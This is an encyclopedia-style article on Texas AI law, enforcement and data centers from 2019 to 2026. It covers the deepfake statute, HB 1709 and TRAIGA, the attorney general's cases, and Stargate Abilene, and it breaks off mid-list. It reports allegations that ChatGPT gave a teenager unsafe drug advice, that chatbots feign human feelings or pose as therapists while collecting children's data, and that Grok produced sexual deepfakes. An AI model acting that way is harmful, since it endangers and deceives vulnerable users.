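# Texas and artificial intelligence: state law, enforcement and data centers, 2019 to 2026

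## From a ban on election deepfakes to a broad AI bill, 2019 to 2025

Texas governs artificial intelligence through a handful of state statutes, and AI companies' data centers there largely through the rules of its electric grid. In 2019 it became the first state to outlaw deepfakes (fabricated videos of real people) in elections. In 2025 it passed a general AI law, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA). OpenAI's flagship Stargate data center campus is in Abilene, in West Texas. Developers have asked to connect new demand equal to several times the grid's record peak.

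The Legislature meets in regular session only in odd-numbered years, from January to about the start of June. If a bill fails in May 2025, legislators cannot take it up again until January 2027 unless the governor calls a special session. Voters elect the attorney general, who enforces most of the state's AI law, separately from the governor. The attorney general therefore does not answer to the governor and can belong to a rival party.

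The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUC), whose members the governor appoints, regulates electric utilities and oversees the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the nonprofit that runs the grid for most of the state. That grid lies within Texas and has few links to neighboring grids, which keeps it largely outside federal regulation of electricity rates. State officials therefore make most decisions about who connects to it and who pays.

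### The 2019 deepfake law

The Senate first passed Senate Bill 751 by 31 votes to 0, and the House passed it by 141 to 3. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019) added two subsections to the state's Election Code, in force since 1 September 2019. They make it an offense to create a deepfake video and cause it to be published or distributed within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The law defines a deepfake video as one "created with the intent to deceive" that appears to show a real person doing something that never happened. The offense is a Class A misdemeanor, which in Texas carries up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $4,000.

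Under that wording, the same person has to make the video and get it published, so a volunteer who only reposts someone else's fake does not break the law. Neither does anyone who releases a fake 31 days before the vote. The law also excludes cloned audio and doctored photographs, because they are not videos. But it is broader than its reputation suggests, because it does not require the use of AI. According to the Texas Legislature's records, the text the Senate passed in April 2019 covered only videos "created with artificial intelligence", and the House removed those words. A video made with ordinary editing software or a hired lookalike could therefore count as a deepfake.

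The deepfake law invites a free-speech objection because it criminalizes political speech in the last weeks of a campaign. According to TCPAWorld's *TEXAS DID IT FIRST* (2024), a Texas appeals court in 2023 held a neighboring subsection unconstitutional in *Ex parte Stafford*, and the state's highest criminal court agreed to review the ruling. That subsection covers campaign messages that misstate their source and, like the deepfake law, requires intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. Nearly all campaign speech has that intent, so the requirement does little to narrow the speech covered. The deepfake law also requires intent to deceive, and a defense of it in court would probably have to rely on that requirement. It has no exception for parody or labeled fakes, so a satirist would need to show that the joke was never meant to fool anyone.

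Sexual deepfakes fall under a separate statute, section 21.165 of the Penal Code, which lawmakers added in 2023. In 2025, lawmakers considered a milder remedy for campaigns, a bill requiring political advertisements to disclose any images, audio or video that AI had substantially altered. The bill was still pending on 23 May, ten days before the session ended, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025).

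### Where the broad bill came from

Texas's path to a general AI law began with a study of how state agencies used AI. House Bill 2060, passed in 2023, created an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council to conduct it. The act also directed the council to review how automated decision systems affected residents' constitutional and legal rights, according to the Texas Legislature's records. Rep. Giovanni Capriglione and Sen. Tan Parker, the Republicans who wrote the bill, sat on the council with five technology experts. Agencies had until 1 July 2024 to report which AI systems they were developing, using or buying, according to Industry Insider, a trade publication on government technology. The council reported in December 2024 and then disbanded.

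Capriglione also chaired the Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence & Emerging Technologies, which the speaker created in April 2024. It held one long hearing that month and published its *Interim Report to the Eighty-Ninth Texas Legislature* (2024) in May. The members used a language model to summarize the testimony and clones of their own voices to deliver the introductory remarks. A disclaimer says that including a witness's recommendation does not mean endorsing it, so the report is hard to treat as a set of findings. Still, the Texas Tribune lists yearly audits of agencies' AI systems and ethics training for state employees among the committee's recommendations. It also credits the committee with the regulatory sandbox, a program that lets approved companies test AI systems for a limited time with some rules suspended.

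The idea of regulating only "high-risk" systems had other sources. The Legislature's technology caucus, which Capriglione chaired, had asked outsiders for advice in January 2024, and Industry Insider reported that his first draft took the high-risk limit from their replies. He had also worked closely with a group of legislators from many states led by Sen. Maroney, a Connecticut Democrat. MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025) traces many of the draft's key features to Maroney's bill. The sandbox and a general sense of alarm came from the local studies, but the core of the draft was a template already circulating elsewhere.

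### What HB 1709 would have required

Capriglione filed the bill on 23 December 2024. Nearly everything in the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709* depended on its definition of a high-risk system, which was any AI system that is "a substantial factor" in a consequential decision. A decision was consequential if it had a material or legal effect on a Texan's access to, or the cost or terms of, such things as a job, a home, a loan, insurance, medical care, schooling, utilities, parole or voting.

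A system's output was a "substantial factor" only if it was considered in the decision, was likely to change the outcome, and weighed more heavily than any other factor. Suppose a landlord bases each decision on a tenant 40 percent on a software score, 45 percent on credit history and 15 percent on references. The software would not be high-risk, even though it may well change who gets the apartment, because credit history counts for more.

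Companies then had duties according to their role:

- A **developer**, who builds a system or substantially modifies one, had to use reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The bill tied that term to discrimination already unlawful under state or federal law. Before supplying the system, the developer also had to hand over a written report on its proper uses, known limits, measured performance and training data.
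- A **distributor**, who puts somebody else's system on the market, owed the same care and had to withdraw a system on learning that it broke the rules.
- A **deployer**, such as a bank or hospital that puts the system to work, had to stop using a system that broke the rules. It also had to tell consumers beforehand that AI might decide their case and which factors it would use, and to report any discrimination it discovered.

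Deployers also had to do most of the recurring paperwork. They had to complete a written impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. It covered the system's purpose, its input and output data, how well it performed, whether it risked discriminating and what the company had done about that risk. Consumers could appeal a decision that harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights and demand an explanation.

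The bill had at least one drafting gap. Its duties of care protected "consumers", but it defined a consumer to exclude anyone acting in an employment context, even though its list of consequential decisions included employment. It is not obvious from the text whether a rejected job applicant had any protection.

The bill also banned some uses outright, including social scoring, which ranks people by their behavior or personal traits. Three of the bans could apply even without intent to harm. Two covered systems that, intentionally or not, distorted people's behavior in harmful ways, one through subliminal or deceptive techniques and the other through the use of traits such as race, age or disability. The third covered any system "capable of producing" child pornography or unlawful sexual deepfakes.

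Only the attorney general could sue. The office could obtain a company's impact assessments and risk policy through a civil investigative demand, a written order to hand over information before any lawsuit. A company had 30 days after notice to fix a violation. Fines ran from $50,000 to $100,000 for each ordinary violation left unfixed, from $80,000 to $200,000 for banned uses or violations that could not be fixed, and up to $40,000 a day for continuing violations. Businesses that counted as small under federal rules were exempt.

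### The Colorado act it resembled

Colorado had passed the first comprehensive state AI law in May 2024, and HB 1709 shared most of its structure. Colorado has since dropped much of that structure, according to summaries by two law firms, ArentFox Schiff (*Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*) and Shook, Hardy & Bacon (*Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*).

| | HB 1709 in Texas | Colorado's original act | Colorado's replacement |
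|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a consequential decision | Automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments | Yearly | Yearly | None |
| Start date | 1 September 2025, as proposed | 30 June 2026, after a delay | 1 January 2027 |
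| Outcome | Replaced by HB 149 in March 2025 | Repealed before it took effect | Signed 14 May 2026 |

Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to block the original Colorado act. On 24 April 2026 the US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side, the first time the federal government had tried to strike down a state AI law, according to LawFuel, a legal news site. A magistrate judge froze enforcement three days later. Colorado's legislators passed the replacement by votes of 57 to 6 and 34 to 1. It keeps mostly transparency and record-keeping requirements and consumer rights, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, a tenth of the top fine in HB 1709. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says xAI's challenge could still delay the January start.

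### The fight over the draft

Free-market groups criticized HB 1709 almost immediately. *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* (Meyer, 2025) collected several of their arguments. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by Alphabet and Microsoft, objected that federal and state discrimination law already covers AI and that the bill would add a third layer. This objection is correct but incomplete. HB 1709 created no new kind of discrimination, but it added a duty to look for discrimination in advance. Whether that duty is wasteful depends on how often biased systems go undetected under existing law, which Omaar's argument does not settle.

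Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, objected that companies modify frontier language models almost monthly, so developers and deployers would constantly be rewriting compliance documents. That seems overstated, because the bill counted only deliberate changes that reasonably increase the risk of algorithmic discrimination. Many updates would not qualify, though a cautious company would have to check each one.

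Critics also warned that the bill might outlaw general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bill's wording supports this concern, since a ban on any system "capable of producing" unlawful sexual images could cover almost any image generator that someone can trick into making them. Even Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who largely supported the bill, thought this provision raised free-speech problems.

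The Texas Civil Justice League, which represents businesses on questions of liability, was glad that Capriglione had removed the consumers' right to sue that was in his earlier draft. But it found the new right of appeal too vague to comply with, and expected consumers who disliked a company's answer to go straight to the attorney general. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued that the original rules would have overwhelmed startups and spared the big incumbents. The bill exempted small businesses, however, which weakens that argument.

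When Capriglione filed the bill, he argued that Texas could write "a blueprint for responsible AI use" for other states, Texas Scorecard reported. The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, argued in its *FAQ for Texas TRAIGA skeptics* that insurance, health care and air travel all thrive under rules that protect both customers and companies.

Scherer's complaint, apart from the image ban, was that the bill was too weak. The *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* draft that circulated before filing had covered any system that was a "contributing" factor in a decision. The filed bill changed the word to "substantial." Scherer told Meyer that this would let a company escape the law by having a human rubber-stamp the software's recommendation, as he said had happened under New York City's law on AI in hiring. His objection is plausible under the three-part test,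 because an employer could always maintain that the human's judgment weighed most.

### Why Capriglione replaced it

On 14 March 2025 Capriglione filed HB 149, under the same name. It dropped the high-risk category, along with the duty of care and the impact assessments. It replaced them with an intent standard, under which a company would be liable for discrimination only if it meant to discriminate. A disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for a protected group from a system that is neutral on its face, would not prove intent by itself. The bans on social scoring and biometric identification now applied only to government. The bill also added a provision for conservatives, a ban on "political viewpoint discrimination" by AI systems.

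The change matters most for careless companies. A lender that never tested its software for bias would have violated HB 1709, but it would violate HB 149 only if someone could show that it intended to discriminate. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) nonetheless justified HB 149 by citing testimony about AI systems that may "inadvertently" compromise privacy or perpetuate bias, a kind of harm that an intent standard does not cover.

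Capriglione did not immediately explain the changes. He did not reply to Pluribus News for *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas*, which instead quoted the technology caucus's director, Spencer Ward, calling the new text "a better reflection of the stakeholder input". The month before, Capriglione had been defending the old version, citing "algorithmic biases" and "censorship concerns" as reasons to demand accountability. In April he described the work to NY1 as "a delicate balancing act". He was more direct in June, when he told IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, "We didn't want to be overburdensome," and listed "listening to industry" among the bill's aims. He contrasted Colorado's regulation of high-risk uses with a Texas law aimed at harm from misuse.

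The Transparency Coalition, in *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), blamed the bill's narrowing on a technology lobby emboldened by President Trump's return to office in January, and wrote that Capriglione's fellow Republicans "felt the weather change" in February. The timing fits, and the Texas Tribune reported that industry had called the first bill too broad and burdensome. Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, told IAPP that Texas may have trimmed its bill to placate members of Congress who wanted to freeze state AI laws. That explains the March rewrite less well, because Capriglione said he had filed HB 149 before Congress proposed the freeze.

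The rewrite won over some opponents but not others. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it "a sensible course correction", but by the time the bill passed he was telling Pluribus News it was still excessive. The Insights Association, a market research trade group, backed HB 149 in the Texas House of Representatives' *Compilation of Public Comments* (2025) for the 26 March hearing. For the same hearing, Czerniawski (2025), of the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, likened HB 1709 to a Virginia bill that Gov. Glenn Youngkin had just vetoed as a threat to the AI industry. HB 1709 never reached a House committee.

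### The session's rules for state agencies

HB 149 became law as TRAIGA in June 2025, and the same session also produced laws on government's own use of AI. Educate Texas' *November 2025 AI Policy Cheat Sheet* (2025) lists two that took effect on 1 September 2025. HB 2818 set up an AI division in the Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, to help public bodies use generative AI. HB 3512 introduced yearly AI training, which at least the cybersecurity coordinator in each school district must take. According to Industry Insider, the department's board has since adopted a statewide AI code of ethics and minimum standards for agencies that buy, build or use AI systems, and department staff have begun certifying training courses.

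## What TRAIGA forbids and how the attorney general polices AI, 2024 to 2026

The Senate passed HB 149 by 31 votes to 0, the House accepted the Senate's changes by 121 to 17, and Gov. Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June 2025. The resulting law, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, including résumé screeners and credit models as well as chatbots. It applies to almost every company, since doing business in Texas or making a product that Texans use is enough, but it forbids those companies very little.

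### The bans

| Banned conduct | Who must obey | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, harm to others or crime | Everyone | Intentionally aiming at that result |
| Impairing rights under the US Constitution | Everyone | Sole intent |
| Unlawful discrimination against a protected class | Everyone, with exceptions for insurers and banks | Intent to discriminate |
| Producing or distributing child pornography or unlawful sexual deepfakes | Everyone | Sole intent |
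| Sexual text conversations in which the system imitates a child | Everyone | Intentional development or distribution |
| Social scoring that may lead to unfair treatment or infringe rights | State and local government | Intent to assign a score |
| Identifying people from biometric data or images gathered online, without consent and in breach of their rights | State and local government | Purpose of identifying a specific person |

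The "sole intent" requirement is very hard to meet. A general-purpose image generator has many uses, so its developer could hardly intend only to produce illegal images. The requirement resolves the concern that HB 1709 would outlaw such models, but the ban now covers little beyond apps built only to make illegal images. The enacted law also lacks the ban on political viewpoint discrimination that was in Capriglione's March draft.

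The two bans on government use of AI do not bind public universities or hospital districts. The definition of biometric data also leaves out data generated from photographs and video, so a police department that runs face recognition on camera footage might fall outside part of the biometric ban.

Government agencies must tell consumers that they are dealing with an AI system, even when it is obvious. Except in an emergency, health care providers who use AI in relation to a patient's treatment must tell the patient by the day treatment starts. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, read this duty as covering private providers too. Employers and lenders have no such duty.

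TRAIGA also preempts any city or county rule on the use of AI systems. This limits what a city can demand of AI companies, but it doesn't cover a city's water contracts. The Austin Chronicle conflated the two when it objected that the clause leaves cities to manage the water and power demands of data centers without authority over the technology behind them. Austin turned instead to its own workforce, and in December 2025 told its city manager to write internal standards on human oversight and to consult the employees' union before AI changes anyone's job. Read literally, the preemption clause might apply even to those standards.

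### The sandbox and the council

Chapter 553 of the act creates the regulatory sandbox, which the Department of Information Resources runs. A company applies with a description of its system, an assessment of the effects on consumers, a plan for limiting harm and proof that it complies with federal AI law. If the department and the agency that regulates the company's field both approve, the company can test the system for up to 36 months without the usual state license. It must report every quarter on performance, risks and user feedback.

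The attorney general cannot punish a participant for breaking a rule that the program has waived. But nobody can waive TRAIGA's own bans, which is why Ferraro and Saber call the program "only a shallow safe harbor". That exception should matter little to an honest company, because the bans are so narrow. The program's value depends more on which licensing rules the other agencies agree to suspend.

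Chapter 554 creates the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council. The governor chooses three members, the lieutenant governor two and the speaker of the House two. The council's tasks include finding laws that hinder innovation, studying whether technology companies have undue influence over regulation, and training state and local officials. It can publish reports and recommendations but cannot adopt binding rules.

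Neither the council nor the private sandbox had made much visible progress by August 2026. GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies* reported that appointments to the council were still pending, more than a year after Abbott signed the law. The six agencies in its title are using a different sandbox, which Senate Bill 1964 created for government's own systems, and the article mentions no company testing anything under TRAIGA. The delays may be connected, because the act requires the department to create the private sandbox "in consultation with the council". Abbott filled a separate board in November 2025, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Eight To Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board* (2025). The department has also published a standard notice that agencies can use to disclose AI.

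### From complaint to penalty

Only the attorney general can bring a case under TRAIGA, and consumers have no right to sue. The process runs as follows:

1. A consumer files a complaint on the attorney general's website. The act gave the office until 1 September 2026 to open the page, and Secure Privacy's *Texas TRAIGA Compliance Requirements*, a guide from a compliance vendor, says it is live.
2. The attorney general may send the company a civil investigative demand. It can ask for the system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs, performance measures, known limits and safeguards, along with any other document reasonably necessary to the investigation.
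3. If the attorney general concludes that the company broke the law, the office must notify it in writing and name the provisions.
4. The company then has a 60-day cure period. If it fixes the violation, documents the fix, changes its policies to prevent a repeat and confirms all this in writing, the attorney general cannot sue.
5. Otherwise the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction, legal costs and penalties. These are $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for an uncurable one, and $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues.

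If a court finds one uncurable violation that continues for 30 more days, the penalties would total between $140,000 ($80,000 plus $2,000 a day) and $1.4 million ($200,000 plus $40,000 a day). This assumes that the court adds the daily penalty to the fixed one, which the wording seems to allow. The act has no rule for counting violations, so the maker of a system that harmed a thousand people might owe far more. If the company holds a state license, the licensing agency can also revoke it and impose a further penalty of up to $100,000, but only after a court has found a violation and the attorney general has recommended the sanctions.

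Companies have several defenses. A developer is not liable if someone else uses its system for a forbidden purpose. A company can also escape liability if it discovered the violation through user feedback or its own testing, or if it substantially complies with a recognized risk framework. The act names the generative AI profile of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes voluntary guidance on managing AI risks. The testing defense does not expressly require the company to have fixed what it found. The act also presumes that a defendant used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", although the chapter no longer requires any, which looks like a leftover from HB 1709.

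If an employer's hiring software rejects applicants over 50 twice as often as younger ones, that pattern does not prove a violation of TRAIGA, because a disparate impact is not sufficient "by itself" to show intent. The attorney general would need further evidence, such as an email asking the vendor to screen out older people. Federal age discrimination law still applies, and it allows some claims without proof of intent.

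The complaint page is for consumers, and TRAIGA, like HB 1709, defines a consumer to exclude anyone acting in an employment context. The ban on discrimination has no such limit, so the attorney general could sue over the hiring tool, but arguably could not use the rejected applicant's complaint to trigger the investigative demand that might turn up the email.

### Can anyone prove intent?

Critics say the intent standard is nearly impossible to meet. Companies rarely write down a wish to discriminate, and a model trained on biased data can produce biased results without anyone intending them. The Austin Chronicle complained that a violation requires proof of intent even when the harm is obvious, and contrasted this with a local survey in which 63 percent of respondents named deepfakes and misinformation as a main concern.

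Ferraro and Saber, lawyers at Crowell & Moring, think the bans are the less important part of the law. They expect many companies to be reviewed under TRAIGA but few to be punished. The attorney general can demand information after a single unsworn complaint, without showing reasonable suspicion. In their example, one Texan complains that a chatbot censors speech, and the attorney general can then demand documents from the local company that offers the chatbot and the out-of-state developer that built the model.

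They are right that this is a real power, and answering a demand can be expensive even for an innocent company. But the power only partly answers the critics. Documents might reveal bad intent, but they cannot help a person harmed by an AI system through carelessness. The attorney general also already had similar investigative powers under older consumer law, so TRAIGA adds less than someone reading only the act might think.

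No lawsuit or settlement under TRAIGA appears to be public as of early December 2026. The attorney general's office may still have used the law, since a violation cured within 60 days leaves no court record. The complaint page was also not due until September. But the attorney general brought a major AI case in October without relying on TRAIGA.

### Ken Paxton's cases

Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general, built his technology cases mostly on older laws. The most flexible is the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), which prohibits false and misleading business practices and carries penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Unlike TRAIGA, it has no 60-day cure period. Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026) warns companies that even calling a technology "safe" in a blog post or an interview could create liability under the DTPA.

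The largest recoveries came from suits over biometric data. Paxton sued Meta in 2022 under the DTPA and the state's biometric law, which requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing identifiers such as face geometry or voiceprints for a commercial purpose. He alleged that Facebook had run face recognition on Texans' photos without consent. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, which ACC's *Taking Stock of the Texas AG's New Focus on Privacy* (2025) describes as the largest settlement ever obtained by a single state. Paxton sued Google in October 2022 over similar claims about faces and voices. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle that suit and claims about location tracking and private browsing.

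TRAIGA has since loosened the biometric law by letting companies train AI on faces and voices without meeting the law's consent rules, unless the system is for identifying specific people. That exemption probably would not have protected Meta, whose software suggested the names of people in photos. But it helps developers of general models, who might otherwise have been the next targets. TRAIGA also added a protection by making clear that people do not consent just because someone else posted their photo online.

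Paxton's first settlement about generative AI was with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals software for summarizing patients' conditions. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which Paxton alleged was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. It settled on 18 September 2024, without a fine, and agreed to disclose its products' limits and how it calculates such figures. Hendershot Cowart, a Texas law firm, treats the case as an example of how the DTPA applies to AI. The case shows that the state could police exaggerated claims about AI well before TRAIGA existed, at least where a company had published a number that investigators could check.

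Paxton has also used a second statute, the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act of 2023, to investigate chatbots used by children. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* explains that the act bars online services from sharing or selling a minor's personal information without a parent's permission and requires tools for parents to manage the child's account. In December 2024 Paxton opened an investigation under that act and the state's general privacy law into Character.AI, whose users talk with invented personalities. In August 2025 he opened another, into Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, a tool for building chatbots. Hudson Cook's *Texas AG Opens Investigation into AI Developers* describes the concern that children might mistake generic responses for real therapy while the companies harvested their data.

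The outcome of these investigations is unclear. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, lists Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox among the companies Paxton had sued or settled with over the previous year, but does not list Character.AI or link Meta's case to AI Studio.

Texas acted against Chinese AI partly for national security reasons. In January 2025 Abbott banned the chatbot DeepSeek and the social apps RedNote and Lemon8, but only on state devices. Two weeks later Paxton announced an investigation of DeepSeek under the state privacy law, alleging ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and asked Apple and Google for information about the app. It is unclear whether the investigation produced any result.

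### The suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

On 23 October 2026 Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Collin County. The petition has two counts, one under the DTPA and one under the SCOPE Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). The first count alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither, and that the chatbot pretends to have human feelings to win users' trust. The second alleges that OpenAI does not verify users' ages or parents' identities, and does not give parents the controls the act requires.

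The petition draws on deaths that are also the subject of other lawsuits. One is the death of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager who died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him he could safely combine kratom, a herbal drug, with Xanax. Others occurred in two mass shootings, at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, whose perpetrators had used ChatGPT beforehand. No court has ruled on any of the Texas claims.

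Paxton wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, the surrender of unlawful gains and an injunction that would:

- bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Texas;
- stop the chatbot from giving advice on suicide, eating disorders or violence;
- prevent OpenAI from releasing any new model to Texans until an independent evaluator, approved by the court, has reviewed its safeguards.

The last demand goes far beyond anything in TRAIGA, or even in HB 1709. A court that granted it would in effect create a licensing system for one company's models, in a state whose legislators had just rejected a much milder form of oversight. A judge therefore seems unlikely to grant it in full.

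The allegations about self-harm resemble TRAIGA's first ban, yet neither count is brought under it, probably because Paxton would have to show that OpenAI intended to encourage suicide. The DTPA lets him argue instead that the company's safety claims were misleading, and he avoids TRAIGA's notice requirement, its cure period and the defense based on the NIST framework.

OpenAI replied that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT and reduce risks. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company also said it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry - not just one company". The main criticism of the suit also concerns its focus on one company. Paxton was then running for the US Senate with heavy funding from Elon Musk, whose company makes the rival chatbot Grok. Critics had faulted Grok for letting users make sexual deepfakes from photos,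 including photos of children. California's attorney general opened an investigation, but Klibanoff reports that Texas took no action against Musk. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had already called Grok a "perfect test case" of whether Texas would enforce its AI laws.

The evidence of favoritism is circumstantial. The Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) had already filed a complaint against OpenAI and Altman in June, and eight more states sued the company nine days before Texas did. TRAIGA's "sole intent" rule would also make a case against a general-purpose product like Grok very difficult. But Paxton did not need TRAIGA to sue OpenAI, and he could have tested the same consumer law on Grok. He lost the Senate race in November, and his successor will decide what to do with the case. The successor has promised more consumer protection, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate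 Implications Of Blue Texas*.

### The federal threat

When Abbott signed HB 149, Congress was considering a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, led the effort in the Senate and tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. He argued that differing state rules would burden startups and slow the United States in its race with China. Opponents, including many Republican governors and attorneys general, said a freeze would leave children and consumers unprotected because Congress had no rules to replace the states'. Cruz's argument is stronger against a law like Colorado's original act, which required yearly assessments, than against TRAIGA, which requires no paperwork from most companies until the attorney general investigates.

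Abbott's signing statement was mostly about this bill. He wrote that he was signing because it was "unclear what federal law may ultimately say", and that if Congress blocked state enforcement, he would instruct executive agencies to protect the state's federal funding. In other words, he was prepared to let TRAIGA go unenforced, though it is less clear whether he could have made the independently elected attorney general comply.

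He never had to try, because the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium, after senators had negotiated a five-year version and then abandoned it. Acuris' *Texas Adds New Type of State AI Law to U.S. Regulatory Mix* argued that this let Paxton extend his lead over other states in AI enforcement.

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Public Citizen correctly objected that a president cannot preempt state law by executive order, but a lawsuit can still put pressure on a state. Colorado replaced its AI act within three weeks of the department joining xAI's case.

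TRAIGA remains in force, and its intent standard gives federal lawyers far fewer grounds to challenge it. Paxton's DTPA cases are even less vulnerable because the DTPA applies to every kind of business, and the moratorium that the House passed in 2025 exempted laws that treat AI the same as other systems.

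## Stargate Abilene and the queue for power, 2024 to June 2026

OpenAI, which Paxton sued in October 2026, also relies on Texas for the first site of Stargate, its $500 billion data center program with the cloud provider Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. The site is in Abilene, about 180 miles west of Dallas.

### The Abilene campus

Lancium, a Texas energy company, owns the land. Crusoe, a data center developer, built the eight buildings and owns them with outside investors. Oracle leases the buildings and owns the chips inside them, and OpenAI uses the chips. OpenAI therefore has the use of one of the world's largest computing sites without owning any of it, which probably made its plans there easier to change in 2026.

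Crews began clearing the land at the end of May 2024, months before the White House announced Stargate in January 2025. The first building was running about 16 months after clearing began, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's database of AI data centers. Each building holds roughly 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and has 103 megawatts of IT power, which runs only the computing equipment.

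Oracle said on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 megawatts. In its entry of 1 November, Epoch AI estimates that all eight are running, at 824 megawatts, and puts the cost at $31.2 billion. It based its estimate for the last two on satellite images. In March, Building 8 looked about as finished as Building 3 had the previous September, so Epoch AI assumed it would take the same seven months to start up. But elsewhere in the entry, Epoch AI dates Building 3's start to late May, which is eight months, so late November is a better guess for Building 8. Epoch AI ranks Abilene third among known AI data centers by IT power, behind sites in Memphis and in New Carlisle, Indiana.

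The planned size of the campus is usually given as 1.2 gigawatts (1,200 megawatts). That figure includes cooling and lighting, so it is consistent with 824 megawatts of IT power. The electricity comes from the grid, including local wind farms, and from gas turbines on the site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) explains that the cooling system circulates liquid in a closed loop and does not evaporate water. This saves water but uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially in a Texas summer.

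### How Microsoft got the expansion

OpenAI had planned to expand the campus to 2.1 gigawatts. In March 2026 Bloomberg and Reuters reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped the expansion after long negotiations over financing and a change in OpenAI's needs. Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect" and said that it and Crusoe were "operating in lockstep" and that two buildings were already running, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026).

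In its statement, Oracle defended the original eight buildings and a separate agreement to develop 4.5 gigawatts for OpenAI around the country, but did not really contradict the reports. Bloomberg's reporter then clarified that this agreement was on track, but the companies "are not moving ahead with the planned expansion lease". OpenAI directed the capacity to other sites.

Bloomberg also reported that Meta was considering the space and that Nvidia was helping the talks along to keep a rival's chips out. Microsoft took the space instead. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that two buildings with 672 megawatts of IT power will start running in September and November 2027. A cancelled lease does not necessarily mean less load on the grid, because another customer may take the space.

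### Other campuses, chips and research

A second Stargate campus is under construction in Shackelford County, 20 kilometers from the first. The developer, Vantage, plans ten buildings and about 2 gigawatts of power, all from on-site gas generators. Vantage promised the first building for late 2026, but a state filing gives February 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months for installing and testing equipment, and projects that the first building will start operating in August 2027 and the last in November 2028. Oracle will own the chips there too.

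The third campus, in Milam County northeast of Austin, belongs to SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary. It is scheduled to reach 1.2 gigawatts by the end of 2028, and SB Energy plans to build new generation and storage to meet most of that demand.

Other AI companies announced projects in Texas in late 2025. Anthropic said in November that it would spend $50 billion on data centers in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a cloud company. That month, Google also promised $40 billion for Texas through 2027, including new campuses in Armstrong and Haskell counties. Meta broke ground in October on a campus in El Paso, which is outside ERCOT's grid, and said it could grow to 1 gigawatt. Tesla has a training cluster called Cortex at its factory near Austin.

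The state also subsidizes chips and research. The Texas CHIPS Act of 2023 created a semiconductor fund, from which the state granted Samsung $250 million in 2025 for its plant in Taylor. Samsung has a contract to make AI chips for Tesla there. Lawmakers gave the University of Texas at Austin $440 million for a semiconductor institute. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the university, worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, and his work there included a method for watermarking a language model's text.

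### Senate Bill 6

Abbott signed the state's main law on data centers and the grid, Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), on 20 June 2025, two days before he signed TRAIGA. SB 6 took effect immediately, according to COMPASS (2025), a guide from the University of Texas at Austin. It covers large loads, meaning single sites that ask to draw 75 megawatts or more, though the PUC may lower that threshold. ERCOT says 75 megawatts would serve 18,750 homes during peak hours.

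The act that the Texas Legislature passed tells the PUC to set standards for interconnection, the process of joining a new user to the grid. Under these standards a developer must:

- pay at least $100,000 for the first study of its request;
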